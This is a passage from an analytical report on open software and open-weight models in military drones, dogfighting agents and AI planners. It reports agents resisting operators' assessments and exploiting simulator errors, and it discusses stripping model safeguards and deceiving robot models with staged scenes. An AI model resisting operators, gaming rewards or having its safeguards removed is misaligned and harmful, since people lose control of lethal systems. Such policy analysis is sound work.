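Bondar's studies of Ukraine and Russia do not necessarily contradict each other. The Ukraine study mostly describes the country's own systems in 2024, before the V2U incidents, and it defines autonomy strictly, as the ability to achieve goals in complex and unpredictable conditions. A drone can fall well short of that and still be an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition. A V2U that picks out a vehicle by itself would meet the Pentagon's definition even if it chose badly. Progress also differs between armies. Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, from August 2026, finds that US drones still need a lot of pilot involvement.

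Most Russian drones with AI are much simpler than the V2U. After an operator locks on to a moving object that stands out from its background, the standard Molniya's homing system follows it without identifying what it is. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025 and about 400 of the more expensive Lancets. The Lancet may use closed civilian software. One of its operators described an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach, and the manufacturer, ZALA Aero, sells a program called IRRA for spotting fires and faults in energy installations. Bondar concludes that the two are probably the same software, although her evidence is mainly the similarity of the names.

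Open models have a clearer role in Russia's wider AI effort. CSIS's Russia study finds that Russian developers mostly build applications for government and the military on foreign open-weight models, including the American Llama, the French Mistral, and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. This finding is about Russian AI in general and does not mean that a language model flies the V2U. Asia Times describes one such application, the command system Svod, which uses YOLO to identify targets in drone video and satellite images, and adapted versions of Mistral and Llama to process written intelligence reports.

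Russia deliberately relies on foreign models. In its national AI strategy, it acknowledges that it has limited access to advanced computing and to international scientific cooperation, and it concentrates on applying technology that others have developed. This reliance is better evidence that openness matters than any of the drones, because Russia would find it difficult and expensive to train comparable models itself. It still has to supply its own data, as Ukraine does. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that in 2025 the Russian military began systematically collecting drone video, flight data and strike results, partly to train AI models.

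### Models that control many kinds of robot

YOLO identifies the objects in a picture, and other software has to decide how to move. A vision-language-action model does both. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Each recording combines camera images, a written instruction and the robot's movements. The developers turn the movements into tokens, for instance by dividing a joint's range into numbered steps, so that the model can predict them as it does words. As with the crack detector, the model learns most of what it needs in the early training, such as what a doorway looks like and what "behind" means. It then learns how to move from the recordings.

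Perlo and colleagues count Nvidia's Isaac GR00T N1 among recent advances in this area and expect open resources from companies such as Physical Intelligence and Unitree to speed up progress.

Conventional robot software is closely tied to one machine. Engineers who replace a wheeled robot with a four-legged one may have to rewrite the program that plans its movements, adjust the one that interprets its cameras, and integrate the two again. A model trained on many kinds of robot has already learned patterns that apply across different bodies, such as how to approach a named object or go around an obstacle. Adapting it to a new machine may only take some recordings of that machine in action. Righetti and Boulanin call such models increasingly "misuse-ready" because someone with a harmful purpose has less engineering left to do.

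Their reasoning is plausible, but they give no example of a weapon built this way. They also note that even experts can find poorly tested or documented software difficult to reuse. The saving would probably be small for a drone, since free autopilots already handle flight and companies such as ZIR have shown that a separate vision program can work alongside one. It could be larger for a ground robot that has to open doors or climb stairs. Some companies, including the US start-up Scout AI, are developing general models for military robots, but the weapons in CSIS's case studies use narrower software.

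An enemy could also try to mislead a general model. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker might arrange a scene or word an instruction to make a vision-language-action model act dangerously, even if safeguards check the images and the text separately. They are mainly concerned with civilian robots, but an army would face the same problem, and its opponents would have a strong incentive to look for such scenes.

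### What fits on a drone

These models are much more limited in combat than in a laboratory. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that general-purpose AI cannot yet match human drone operators. Small, narrow models are fast but cannot handle many of the complicated decisions required in battle. Large models can reason about a situation but are too slow for many drone tasks and have not proved reliable when conditions change.

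Generative models can be slow to make decisions on a drone's onboard computer. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tested them on civilian drone tasks using a small onboard computer. The fastest model took about four seconds per decision, and another took about seventeen. At 20 metres per second, a drone would follow its old plan for about 80 metres while waiting for the first model and 340 metres while waiting for the second. Such delays may be acceptable for occasional decisions about the mission, which is the use the researchers intended, but not for chasing a vehicle.

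*Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) used PX4 in a simulator and found that a larger model did worse. On hardware with limited computing power, an 11-billion-parameter model took more than 31 seconds on average to answer, and long delays left the drone hovering in loops. Results improved when a fast, simple controller handled flight stability and the large model only interpreted ambiguous situations.

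Smaller models can respond faster, but they make more mistakes. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) tested language models on missions for a simulated drone running ArduPilot. Of seven models accessed online, three passed nine out of ten missions. Three open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, running on a laptop on the ground, passed at most two out of eight, and one of those two only required the drone to stay inside a boundary, which the server enforced anyway. Shortening the list of commands for three of the small models showed that their own errors were the main cause of the failures, rather than overload from long lists. The gap is large, although the exact scores mean little because each model attempted each mission only once.

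A model with a narrower task can be small and fast. LiteVLA-H, a vision-language-action model for drones, has only 256 million parameters and produces nearly 20 actions per second, according to PulseAugur's *LiteVLA-H model enables dual-rate vision-language-action inference for drones*, an automated summary of the research. It can steer quickly and describe a scene more slowly, but these abilities do not show that it could plan a mission or tell a soldier from a farmer.

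Memory is another obstacle. By the same formula as for the crack detector, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, and one with a trillion needs 500. More memory and computing power require a heavier, more expensive chip that drains the battery faster. The model could instead run elsewhere and send its decisions by radio, but the enemy can jam the link. GovAI therefore expects armed forces to put sophisticated autonomy first on remote computers and on small numbers of large, expensive drones.

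It forecasts that models as capable as today's best will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones. This assumes that drone hardware limits stay the same and that models keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate. The forecast covers only what a drone could physically carry. A model might fit in memory but still run too slowly or fail in smoke, and the best models in data centres will have improved in the meantime.

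These limits do not prevent cruder autonomous weapons. The V2U appears to need only a narrow vision model and a commander who accepts its mistakes. GovAI expects armed forces to use less reliable autonomy anyway, especially for non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly troops. The strikes on petrol stations suggest that Russia has not limited its use in this way.

If more capable models become small enough to run on drones, open weights will have a practical advantage. A drone without a radio link has to carry its model on board, and its developers need the weights to train it on military data. The leading US companies keep their weights private, restrict military uses and put little effort into versions that run outside data centres. Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, but the best ones are Chinese, so the US military may have to choose between a Chinese model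 and a weaker American one. GovAI suggests that US companies consider building compact models for the military to buy, which would give it a capable alternative without releasing the weights publicly.

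## Open reinforcement-learning tools and language models in combat decision-making

Most of the software in the drones described so far either flies the aircraft or recognises objects, and a person or a fixed rule decides what to do next. Researchers are also developing software that chooses its own moves against an opponent. Some train it by trial and error (reinforcement learning), while others give a language model a written objective and have it draw up a plan. Both groups use open software, but there is much less public evidence of the resulting systems in combat than of open autopilots.

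### How reinforcement learning works

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to learn to catch a ball rolling across a gym floor. The state is the information that matters at a given moment, such as the positions and speeds of the robot and the ball. An action is something the robot can do, such as turning left or speeding up. After each action, the state changes and the robot receives a reward, a number that its designers use to mark good and bad results. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. In most current systems, it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

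A good policy has to look beyond the next reward. Engineers therefore score a whole attempt by its discounted return:

G = Σ γᵗ rₜ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the robot earns 1 point for a step that brings it closer to the ball, loses 1 point for a step that takes it farther away, and earns 10 points for touching the ball. It can drive straight after the ball, getting closer at every step but not reaching it within three steps. Or it can head for the spot where the ball will bounce back off the wall. On this route it moves away from the ball on the first step, stays the same distance from it on the second, and reaches it on the third.

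| Step | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Reward for following the ball | Reward for heading to the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 10 |
| Discounted return | | 2.71 | 7.1 |

Heading to the wall is clearly better here. But if the designers set γ at 0.5, the weights become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and following the ball scores 1.75 against 1.5 for heading to the wall. The robot would learn to chase the ball around the room, because the 10 points come too late to justify the detour.

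At the start of training, the robot acts more or less at random. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely in similar states. Training can take millions of attempts, so engineers prefer a simulator that runs much faster than real time.

A general reinforcement-learning toolkit contains learning algorithms, code for building neural networks and tools for running many attempts in parallel, but nothing specific to a particular task. The simulator calculates what happens after each action, and the designers define the reward. An open standard called Gymnasium, formerly OpenAI Gym, connects these parts. The learning program sends an action in a fixed format and gets back the new state and the reward.

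An engineer can keep a reinforcement-learning toolkit and change the task. In a thesis on simulated dogfights, Greco (2026) first tested agents, meaning programs that act on a policy, in simple Gymnasium pursuit games. Greco then moved the same training setup to JSBSim, an open flight simulator that reproduces how a real aircraft responds to its controls. The choice of aircraft, opponent and reward made this second stage military.

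### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a competition in 2019 and 2020 to test whether software could learn close-range air combat. It selected eight teams, including a university research institute, several small companies and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and announced that all of them would use the flight simulator JSBSim with a publicly available model of the F-15C fighter (DARPA, 2019). By the final, the simulated aircraft was an F-16.

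The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulated arena in which the agents competed. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), open-source software let the laboratory finish it on schedule. Competitors only had to supply their agents, and within four months the leading agents were flying in a way that resembled a fighter pilot's basic manoeuvres.

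The winner was Falco, an agent from Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people. Its parts had several origins:

| Part | What Falco used | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Flight physics | JSBSim | Open-source project |
| Connection to the simulator | Interface modelled on OpenAI Gym | Johns Hopkins, following an open standard |
| Practice opponents | Scripted and trained agents, plus a league of Heron's own | Johns Hopkins and Heron |
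| Learning algorithm | Proximal policy optimization (PPO) | Published method |
| Reward | Mainly the angle and distance to the opponent | Heron |

PPO limits how much the policy can change in one round of training, so that a few lucky attempts do not ruin what the agent has learned. Heron began with a different algorithm and switched to PPO in early 2020 when its results stopped improving, its vice president, Brett Darcey, told Overt Defense (*Exclusive Interview*, 2020).

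The choice of opponents also matters, because an agent that always practises against the same one may learn tricks that don't work against others. The Johns Hopkins laboratory dealt with this through self-play, in which its newest agent fought a pool of older versions of itself, facing the skilled ones more often. Once the agent won often enough, the laboratory added a frozen copy of it to the pool and continued training. Heron's league was similar. According to The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*, it had more than 100 agents with different goals, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft.

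Darcey said Falco had 31 years of simulated flight experience. The interviewer mentioned 4 billion training steps, and Darcey thought each step was a tenth of a second, which would total only about 13 years. Either figure is far more flying time than a human pilot accumulates in a career, and the training reportedly took five weeks.

Falco beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4 in the final on August 20, 2020. It then won all five fights against "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) attributes the 5–0 result to "aggressive and precise maneuvers". Many of the kills came from gunfire as the two aircraft flew towards each other, a tactic nobody at Heron had programmed. According to Darcey, the agents in the league had become so good at conventional manoeuvring that their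 fights often ended in draws, and those that learned to shoot head-on started to win.

### Was Falco built on AdeptRL?

Heron had published its own open reinforcement-learning toolkit, AdeptRL, under the GPL. In *AI Fighter Falco Beats Human Pilot in Simulated Dogfight*, Programmer DD reports that Falco came out of AdeptRL and attributes the claim to Heron. If true, this would be a striking case of a free, general-purpose toolkit producing a combat agent. However, the page is a repost of a Chinese news item that relies on the British site The Register.

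Better sources do not confirm it. The project page, Heron Systems' *adeptRL* (2018), lists two learning algorithms, neither of which is PPO. It mentions a victory in a competition based on the video game Doom but not the AlphaDogfight Trials. Darcey did not name AdeptRL when Overt Defense asked him how Heron had trained Falco. Defense Advancement's *Shield AI Acquires AI Fighter Pilot Software Firm*, which announces Heron's sale to the defence company Shield AI, calls the framework behind Heron's success in the trials "proprietary".

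Some circumstantial evidence connects Falco to AdeptRL. The project page credits the Doom victory to a Ben Bell, and a Benjamin Bell was among the Heron engineers who explained Falco publicly. Heron could also have added PPO and the league to a private copy of AdeptRL. The GPL would have allowed this, since a company can keep its changes private as long as it does not distribute the modified program. But this is a guess, and it remains unconfirmed that Falco was built on AdeptRL. The open software that certainly contributed was JSBSim and the other open parts of the arena.

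### What Falco knew about its opponent

Falco received the exact position and speed of the other aircraft throughout every fight. A real fighter pilot has to work these out from radar, cameras and eyesight, while the opponent tries to make that difficult. Aviation Today (2020) reported that an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called Falco's aim "superhuman" but warned that such perfect information never exists in real combat.

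Banger flew in a virtual-reality headset, and The Decoder considers its low resolution a distinct disadvantage. But DeMay and colleagues say they designed the headset's display to give the pilot the same information as the Falco agent, including the opponent's distance and closing speed. Both accounts can be right, because Banger had to find and interpret the numbers on a display while flying, whereas Falco received them directly ten times a second.

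The rules probably helped Falco too. The aircraft had only guns, which rewarded precise aiming at short range. Darcey said a human pilot would not make the head-on passes that Falco preferred. A small error in such a pass could kill both pilots. He agreed that the agent had a great advantage. He thought the trials were meant to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously, and that they had done so.

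The reality gap between simulation and flight adds problems unrelated to the opponent. Wind pushes a real aircraft around, its controls respond with a delay, and the simulator's equations are only approximate. An agent may learn to exploit errors in those equations during training, because a manoeuvre that is impossible in real flight can earn the same reward as a good one.

Heron planned to first put the agent in a cheap drone with a wingspan of two or three feet, because it expected crashes. A computer would supply the position of an imaginary opponent. If the agent could control the drone, Heron would gradually replace this perfect information with data closer to what sensors provide.

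### From the simulator to the F-16

The trials were a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger DARPA programme that aimed to put such agents in real aircraft. After Shield AI bought Heron in 2021, TWZ reported that Heron's AI was headed for the L-39 jet trainer.

The best-known flights used the X-62A, a single modified F-16. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes its mock combat against a crewed fighter as the first dogfight between an AI and a human in real aircraft. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in it. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported that the AI manoeuvred at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a crewed jet.

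These flights showed that an agent could handle a real fighter at high speed, but they left the information problem largely unsolved. The test pilot Gregory Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the X-62A's agent received all the data it needed from the opposing aircraft, not from sensors. The opponent was in effect reporting its own position, as Banger's aircraft had in the simulator. That data might be fewer than 100 numbers, whereas sensors can produce megabits of data every second, some of it false.

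In 2026 the tests moved closer to ordinary military conditions. On July 16, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling a standard F-16 in flight, with a person supervising. The aircraft is one of several the Air Force has converted under its VENOM programme. According to the Taiwanese news report *國防高階研究計劃局詳述AI控F-16測試 美空軍推進自主戰力* (林, 2026), the conversion kit leaves the F-16's core software unchanged and lets the pilot switch between manual and AI control. DARPA plans to use the converted aircraft as the main test platform for its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which will move on to tests with several aircraft at once.

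Three weeks later, Ryan (2026) reported in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that the X-62A had used an infrared sensor to guide itself into position to intercept a live target, a T-38 jet. An aircraft that has to find its opponent with its own sensor lacks part of the advantage Falco had. This is still far from fighting an enemy who is hiding, jamming and shooting back. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and that combat at longer distances is the next step.

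It is hard to say how much open software contributed to these aircraft, because published accounts do not identify the code that flew on the X-62A or the converted F-16s. The trials gave DARPA a cheap way to test the idea and attract companies that had never worked for it, and JSBSim made that easier. Search puts the cost of ACE at tens of millions of dollars, with hundreds of specialists and years of work on specialised software and hardware. One team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained an agent that flew on the X-62A within six months, which was fast by the programme's standards. The team could do this because the programme provided the aircraft, the test pilots and a long series of safety checks, none of which comes with open software.

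### B-ACE and Tunnel

Civilian and military engineers both use JSBSim's flight model, whereas B-ACE and Tunnel are training environments published explicitly for air combat.

Search's own project, Tunnel, combines the flight dynamics of an F-16 with the Gymnasium standard in three files and fewer than 300 lines of code. The basic task is to fly about 1.5 nautical miles through a tunnel four wingspans wide without touching the walls. The agent moves the stick, rudder and throttle, and simulated sensors measure its distance from the walls. Users can change the sensors, task and reward, and add opponents.

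Search wants military planners to test ideas themselves instead of waiting for a research team. He estimates that researchers can need months to learn to customise an existing air-combat simulator, but only days to make the same changes in Tunnel. He argues that closer cooperation between researchers and planners "can translate to a national military advantage", but does not explain why the advantage would belong to one nation when anyone can download the code. A country with aircraft and test ranges might reasonably expect to gain most from faster experiments, but rival air forces have these too.

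B-ACE simulates air combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on radar and missiles and several aircraft usually fight together. Its lead developer, Andre Kuroswiski, is a lieutenant colonel and fighter pilot in the Brazilian Air Force, which supports his doctoral research. *B-ACE* (Kuroswiski, Wu and Passaro, 2024) presents the simulator as a response to limited access to military simulators. These usually contain restricted information, so researchers in different countries cannot repeat or compare each other's experiments. The US Air Force's AFSIM is open only to the Pentagon's partners, and the Brazilian Air Force does not publish its own simulator.

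The team built B-ACE almost entirely from civilian components. The simulation runs on Godot, a free video game engine released under the permissive MIT licence. Gymnasium and its multi-agent counterpart, PettingZoo, connect the simulation to standard learning software. Kuroswiski and colleagues state that they have no partnership with the Godot project. Someone who improved how Godot handles moving objects for a racing game may therefore have contributed to air-combat research without knowing it.

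B-ACE greatly simplifies air combat. Its aircraft do not use up fuel and always fly at full thrust, and allies always have complete information about each other. The agents choose a heading, an altitude and how hard to turn, and the simulator assumes the aircraft can carry out these choices, so the agents do not learn to fly. This limits what they must learn to tactics, such as when to approach and when to retreat, and speeds up training.

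Kuroswiski and colleagues recommend B-ACE for early research and do not expect it to replace closed simulators, which contain much of an air force's doctrine and secret knowledge. An agent from B-ACE would have been trained on simplified aircraft and missiles, so an air force would have to retrain it on realistic ones before it was useful. B-ACE probably helps universities and smaller air forces that cannot use the American simulators the most, since they would otherwise have to build something similar before starting their research.

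### Language models as planners

A reinforcement-learning agent such as Falco is very good at one task and useless at others. Falco could not accept an order from a person. A language model, by contrast, can interpret an order in plain language and propose a plan for a new situation, but nobody has trained it through millions of simulated battles to find out which plans win.

Developers use a language model as a planner by giving it an objective, a description of the situation and a list of commands it may issue. The model writes a command, and ordinary software carries it out and reports the result as text. The model then writes the next command.

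The best-known Chinese example is ChatBIT, a language model trained to answer questions on military subjects. Six Chinese researchers described it in a June 2024 paper, which Reuters reported on that November. Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They built ChatBIT from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. They intended it for gathering and processing intelligence, and hoped to extend it later to strategic planning and command decisions.

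The researchers reported that ChatBIT did better than some models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this. They trained it on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, a Meta executive, called that a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a large model, and doubted that the researchers had achieved much. Her comparison is a little unfair, since further training normally needs far less data than training from scratch, and she had an interest in playing down the story. But the paper did not show that ChatBIT gave good military advice, or that anyone in the PLA used it outside the laboratory.

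By 2025, Chinese military interest had shifted to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, and reported in October that a dozen tenders from PLA bodies that year had mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed existed. The tenders and the unveiling show interest in buying and selling such systems, but they are not evidence of use in the field.

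Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, so the assessments cannot have been very deep. The claim also covers only speed, and a commander would want to know how often the system's preferred option was a good one.

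US forces are also interested in OpenAI's open-weight models, which units could run offline and adapt to sensitive work. *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, summarises a Wired article on the subject.

Leading commercial models often refuse this kind of work. Defense One (2026) reports a study in which agents derived from the best-known models rejected about 98 percent of military commanders' orders. One of the researchers now develops models in a different way, which gives him some reason to stress the problem, and the rate would also depend heavily on which orders the study used. Still, a model that refused even a fifth of its orders would be a poor planner for an army. This makes open weights more attractive, because developers can train the refusals away.

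An obedient model can still be unreliable, however. Other researchers quoted by Defense One point out that an AI agent, unlike a drone following waypoints, can misinterpret an instruction or resist an operator's assessment of the situation. They argue that current rules provide no way to detect or measure such failures.

### Scout AI's demonstration

In February 2026 the US start-up Scout AI announced that its system, Fury, had used language models to turn a commander's plain-language objective into a coordinated attack by a ground vehicle and several drones in central California (Scout AI, 2026). The company said it had used no scripted control or manual operation.

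TechSpot, relaying a report in Wired, says the system used a model with more than 100 billion parameters to interpret the order and plan the mission. That model passed instructions to smaller models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicle and the drones, and these commanded the driving and flying software. With no human intervention after the order, the vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, which headed for an empty truck. One of them set off an explosive charge on impact.

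This arrangement avoids some of the delays that made large models unsuitable for flying a drone in earlier tests, because faster software handles the steering. Each of the smaller models would still need about 5 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, which is too much for the cheapest drones.

Wired reported that the large model was an open one with its restrictions removed, and that Scout AI would not identify it. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes Fury's software as proprietary. Both can be true if Scout AI built its own product around someone else's model, as Auterion did with PX4. OODA Loop, summarising a visit by the news site TechCrunch, also reports that Fury builds on existing language models. Scout AI's technology chief compared this to recruiting an 18-year-old who already has a general education and only needs military training. While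 the model remains unidentified, outsiders cannot check its licence or work out how much of Fury's ability came from it.

Under the Pentagon's definitions, whether Fury acted as an autonomous weapon depends on the commander's order. If the commander identified that particular truck, the attack was semi-autonomous, however many decisions the software made on the way. If the software had to choose among several vehicles, the attack was autonomous.

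The demonstration was also an easy test, because the target did not move or defend itself. The company staged and filmed it, and there is no published count of failed attempts. OODA Loop reports that Scout AI intends Fury for logistics first and for autonomous weapons later. Russia's command system Svod is closer to everyday military use, but its language models process reports and do not direct attacks.

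## How much military capability open release adds

Open-source code is used in attack drones, ground robots and simulated dogfights, but its use does not show how much military capability it adds. An army without ArduPilot might have bought a different autopilot and flown the same mission.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for assessing it in large AI models, adapted from threat analysis in computer security. Suppose an armed group would carry out ten attacks a year with shop-bought drones, and twelve if it could also download a free autopilot. The autopilot's marginal risk is two attacks a year, even if the group used it in all twelve.

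The framework has six steps. An assessor first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then establishes how large the risk already is and how well existing defences cope with it. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open release increases the risk. For example, a model that repeats biology from Wikipedia poses a risk that already exists, whereas open image models made it much easier to fabricate sexual images of specific people. The assessor then considers how easily defenders could respond, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

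Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies did not demonstrate a marginal risk, but this does not show that the risk is small. The assessment also depends on the baseline, because open release usually looks less dangerous when compared with a closed online service whose safeguards sometimes fail than when compared with no release at all.

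None of the seven studies concerned robots. The framework also assumes that the use is misuse, which does not fit a state that arms itself lawfully. For such a state, the same comparison measures added military capability, and people will disagree about whether this is a risk or a benefit.

### A major power

The United States could replace almost any single open toolkit. Without JSBSim, DARPA could have commissioned a flight simulator for its dogfighting competition, though the competition would have started later and perhaps drawn fewer competitors. But money does not guarantee good software. The Army turned to shared robot code after decades of investment had brought disappointingly slow progress.

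Replacing all open software at once would be far harder. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren, 2024) reports that more than 96 percent of civil and military codebases contain open-source software, and that Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites run operating systems derived from Linux. But the 96 percent figure counts general-purpose software of every kind, so it is a poor measure of how much military capability a drone toolkit adds.

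Russia probably gains more from open-weight models than from open autopilots, because it is short of computing power. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours on data-centre processors, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate would have cost about $6 million to rent at early 2024 prices. That is within a defence ministry's budget, but it excludes the data, the engineers and the failed attempts, and a country under sanctions cannot simply rent the processors. CSIS's Russia study reports that the country's national AI strategy aims to raise computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second).

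President Putin said in November 2025 that defence must rely exclusively on AI developed in Russia. If the government enforced this, developers would have to stop using the foreign models they now build on, and the resulting delay would be a fair measure of how much capability open weights had added.

A major power can also copy a weapon whose design nobody has openly released. The US attack drone LUCAS is a reverse-engineered version of Iran's Shahed. SpektreWorks, which makes LUCAS, may have as few as fifteen employees. According to the Carnegie Endowment study of military AI, the company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

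### A small state at war

Without Betaflight and ArduPilot, Ukraine could have bought closed autopilots, modified consumer drones as Russia has done, or written its own flight software. The open code therefore probably saved mainly time, and how much depends on the alternative. If a Ukrainian team needed a year to write and test an autopilot and a month to adapt a free one, open code would save it eleven months. If a foreign supplier could deliver a closed autopilot in two months, the saving would shrink to one month. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

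Even one month matters a great deal to a country under invasion. A foreign supplier may also refuse to sell, run out of stock or lose its export permission, and a small state has fewer alternatives than a large one. Open release therefore probably helps small states more than major powers.

Ukraine also saved time by changing its procedures and being willing to accept failures. One soldier told Jake Steckler, who wrote the Carnegie study, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Before 2022, testing and approving an unmanned system took an average of one to two years, and the government has cut this to as little as two weeks, according to the study.

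Russia has access to the same code, so Ukraine's advantage from openness is its own gain minus Russia's. This could be small even if both gains are large.

### An armed group

Righetti and Boulanin point out that only a few well-resourced actors, such as states, can produce nuclear and biological weapons, while any motivated person or group could build a mobile weapon from open designs, open software and commercial parts. This is a good reason to worry about drones, but it does not show how much the open software contributes compared with the parts.

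An armed group without open software would most likely use a consumer drone with the manufacturer's software. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, opposes the weaponisation of its products, yet fighters have used them on a massive scale. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares this to the Islamic State's fondness for Toyota pick-up trucks. The report adds that civilian drones increasingly come with features for autonomous navigation and for tracking people and objects. Closed products therefore already give an armed group much of what it could get from open software.

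Open software can still spare a group from having to recruit skilled people it would struggle to find. It also gives the group control over the whole program, whereas a commercial maker can build in restrictions such as no-fly zones. The Islamic State reportedly used open software to get around such zones, but the evidence is thin, and closed products can be tampered with too. Open flight-control software therefore seems to add fairly little to the risk from armed groups at present. It would add more if makers locked down their consumer drones more effectively, because open software would then be harder to replace.

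### Barriers that software does not remove

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, identifies eight barriers that slow the US military's adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as his main example. He also considers which barriers would fall in an all-out war with an equally strong opponent.

| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, though the hardest problems may remain |
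| Culture | The Army paired Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, although units had begun leaving the drones behind | Early resistance, then change |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems and had delivered hundreds by its August 2025 deadline | Much faster decisions |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly blocked the retirement of the Global Hawk drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
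| Industry | One manufacturer says US-built drones cost 100 times more because of limits on Chinese components | Higher output, but expensive labour and missing parts |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, needed six years of work after its first flight | Faster tests, with some minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | A warship captain postponed an AI-based update during fighting with the Houthis in 2024 | Training and reorganisation still take months or years |
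| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some faster approvals, but commanders keep their authority |

Open code removes part of the technical barrier, and common interfaces make integration somewhat easier, but open code does little about the rest. In the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition, SkyFall, the Ukrainian maker of the Shrike, scored 99.3 out of 100 and beat its nearest rival by more than ten points. American companies can download the same open flight software as Ukrainian ones, so access to it cannot explain the gap. Judges looked at qualities such as ease of use and speed of production, where Ukraine has wartime experience and much lower wages. One Ukrainian electronics manufacturer pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

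The need for trained pilots also limits how much capability open release adds. Soldiers in Ukraine say that a pilot needs roughly three months to become minimally effective with a first-person-view drone, and the country trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Ukraine would probably not have trained so many if software could already replace them.

Steckler's study does not isolate the effect of open software, and it mostly covers one very large military. An armed group has no procurement office, legislature or legal review to slow it down. It still needs parts, people and somewhere to work, but software may make up a larger share of what it lacks. The barriers that slow the Pentagon are therefore less reassuring when the user is a small group.

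### Scoring the likelihood of misuse

Righetti and Boulanin propose a way for roboticists to assess their own work before release. They judge the likelihood of misuse partly by the nature and maturity of the work. Research on swarms offers more opportunities for misuse than research on surgical robots, and a theoretical paper takes more effort to misuse than a finished software package. They also consider how the work is shared, since a public code repository reaches more people than a journal behind a paywall, and a compiled library with few functions is harder to alter than source code. A third factor is the expertise needed to use the work, because even specialists may be unable to use badly documented code.

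The assessor also judges how severe the harm would be, based on whom it would affect, whether it would happen once or repeatedly, how large an area it would cover, and whether it would follow directly from the misuse. The assessor scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 each and multiplies the two scores.

| | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood (1) | 1: low risk | 2: low risk | 3: medium risk |
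| Medium likelihood (2) | 2: low risk | 4: medium risk | 6: high risk |
| High likelihood (3) | 3: medium risk | 6: high risk | 9: high risk |

The caption to their matrix counts scores of 1–3 as low risk, 4–6 as medium and 6–9 as high, which puts 6 in two bands. The matrix itself marks 3 as medium and 6 as high. The discrepancy matters because the bands determine what a developer should do. Low-risk work may need no action, medium-risk work needs measures to reduce the risk, and high-risk work needs drastic measures or should not go ahead.

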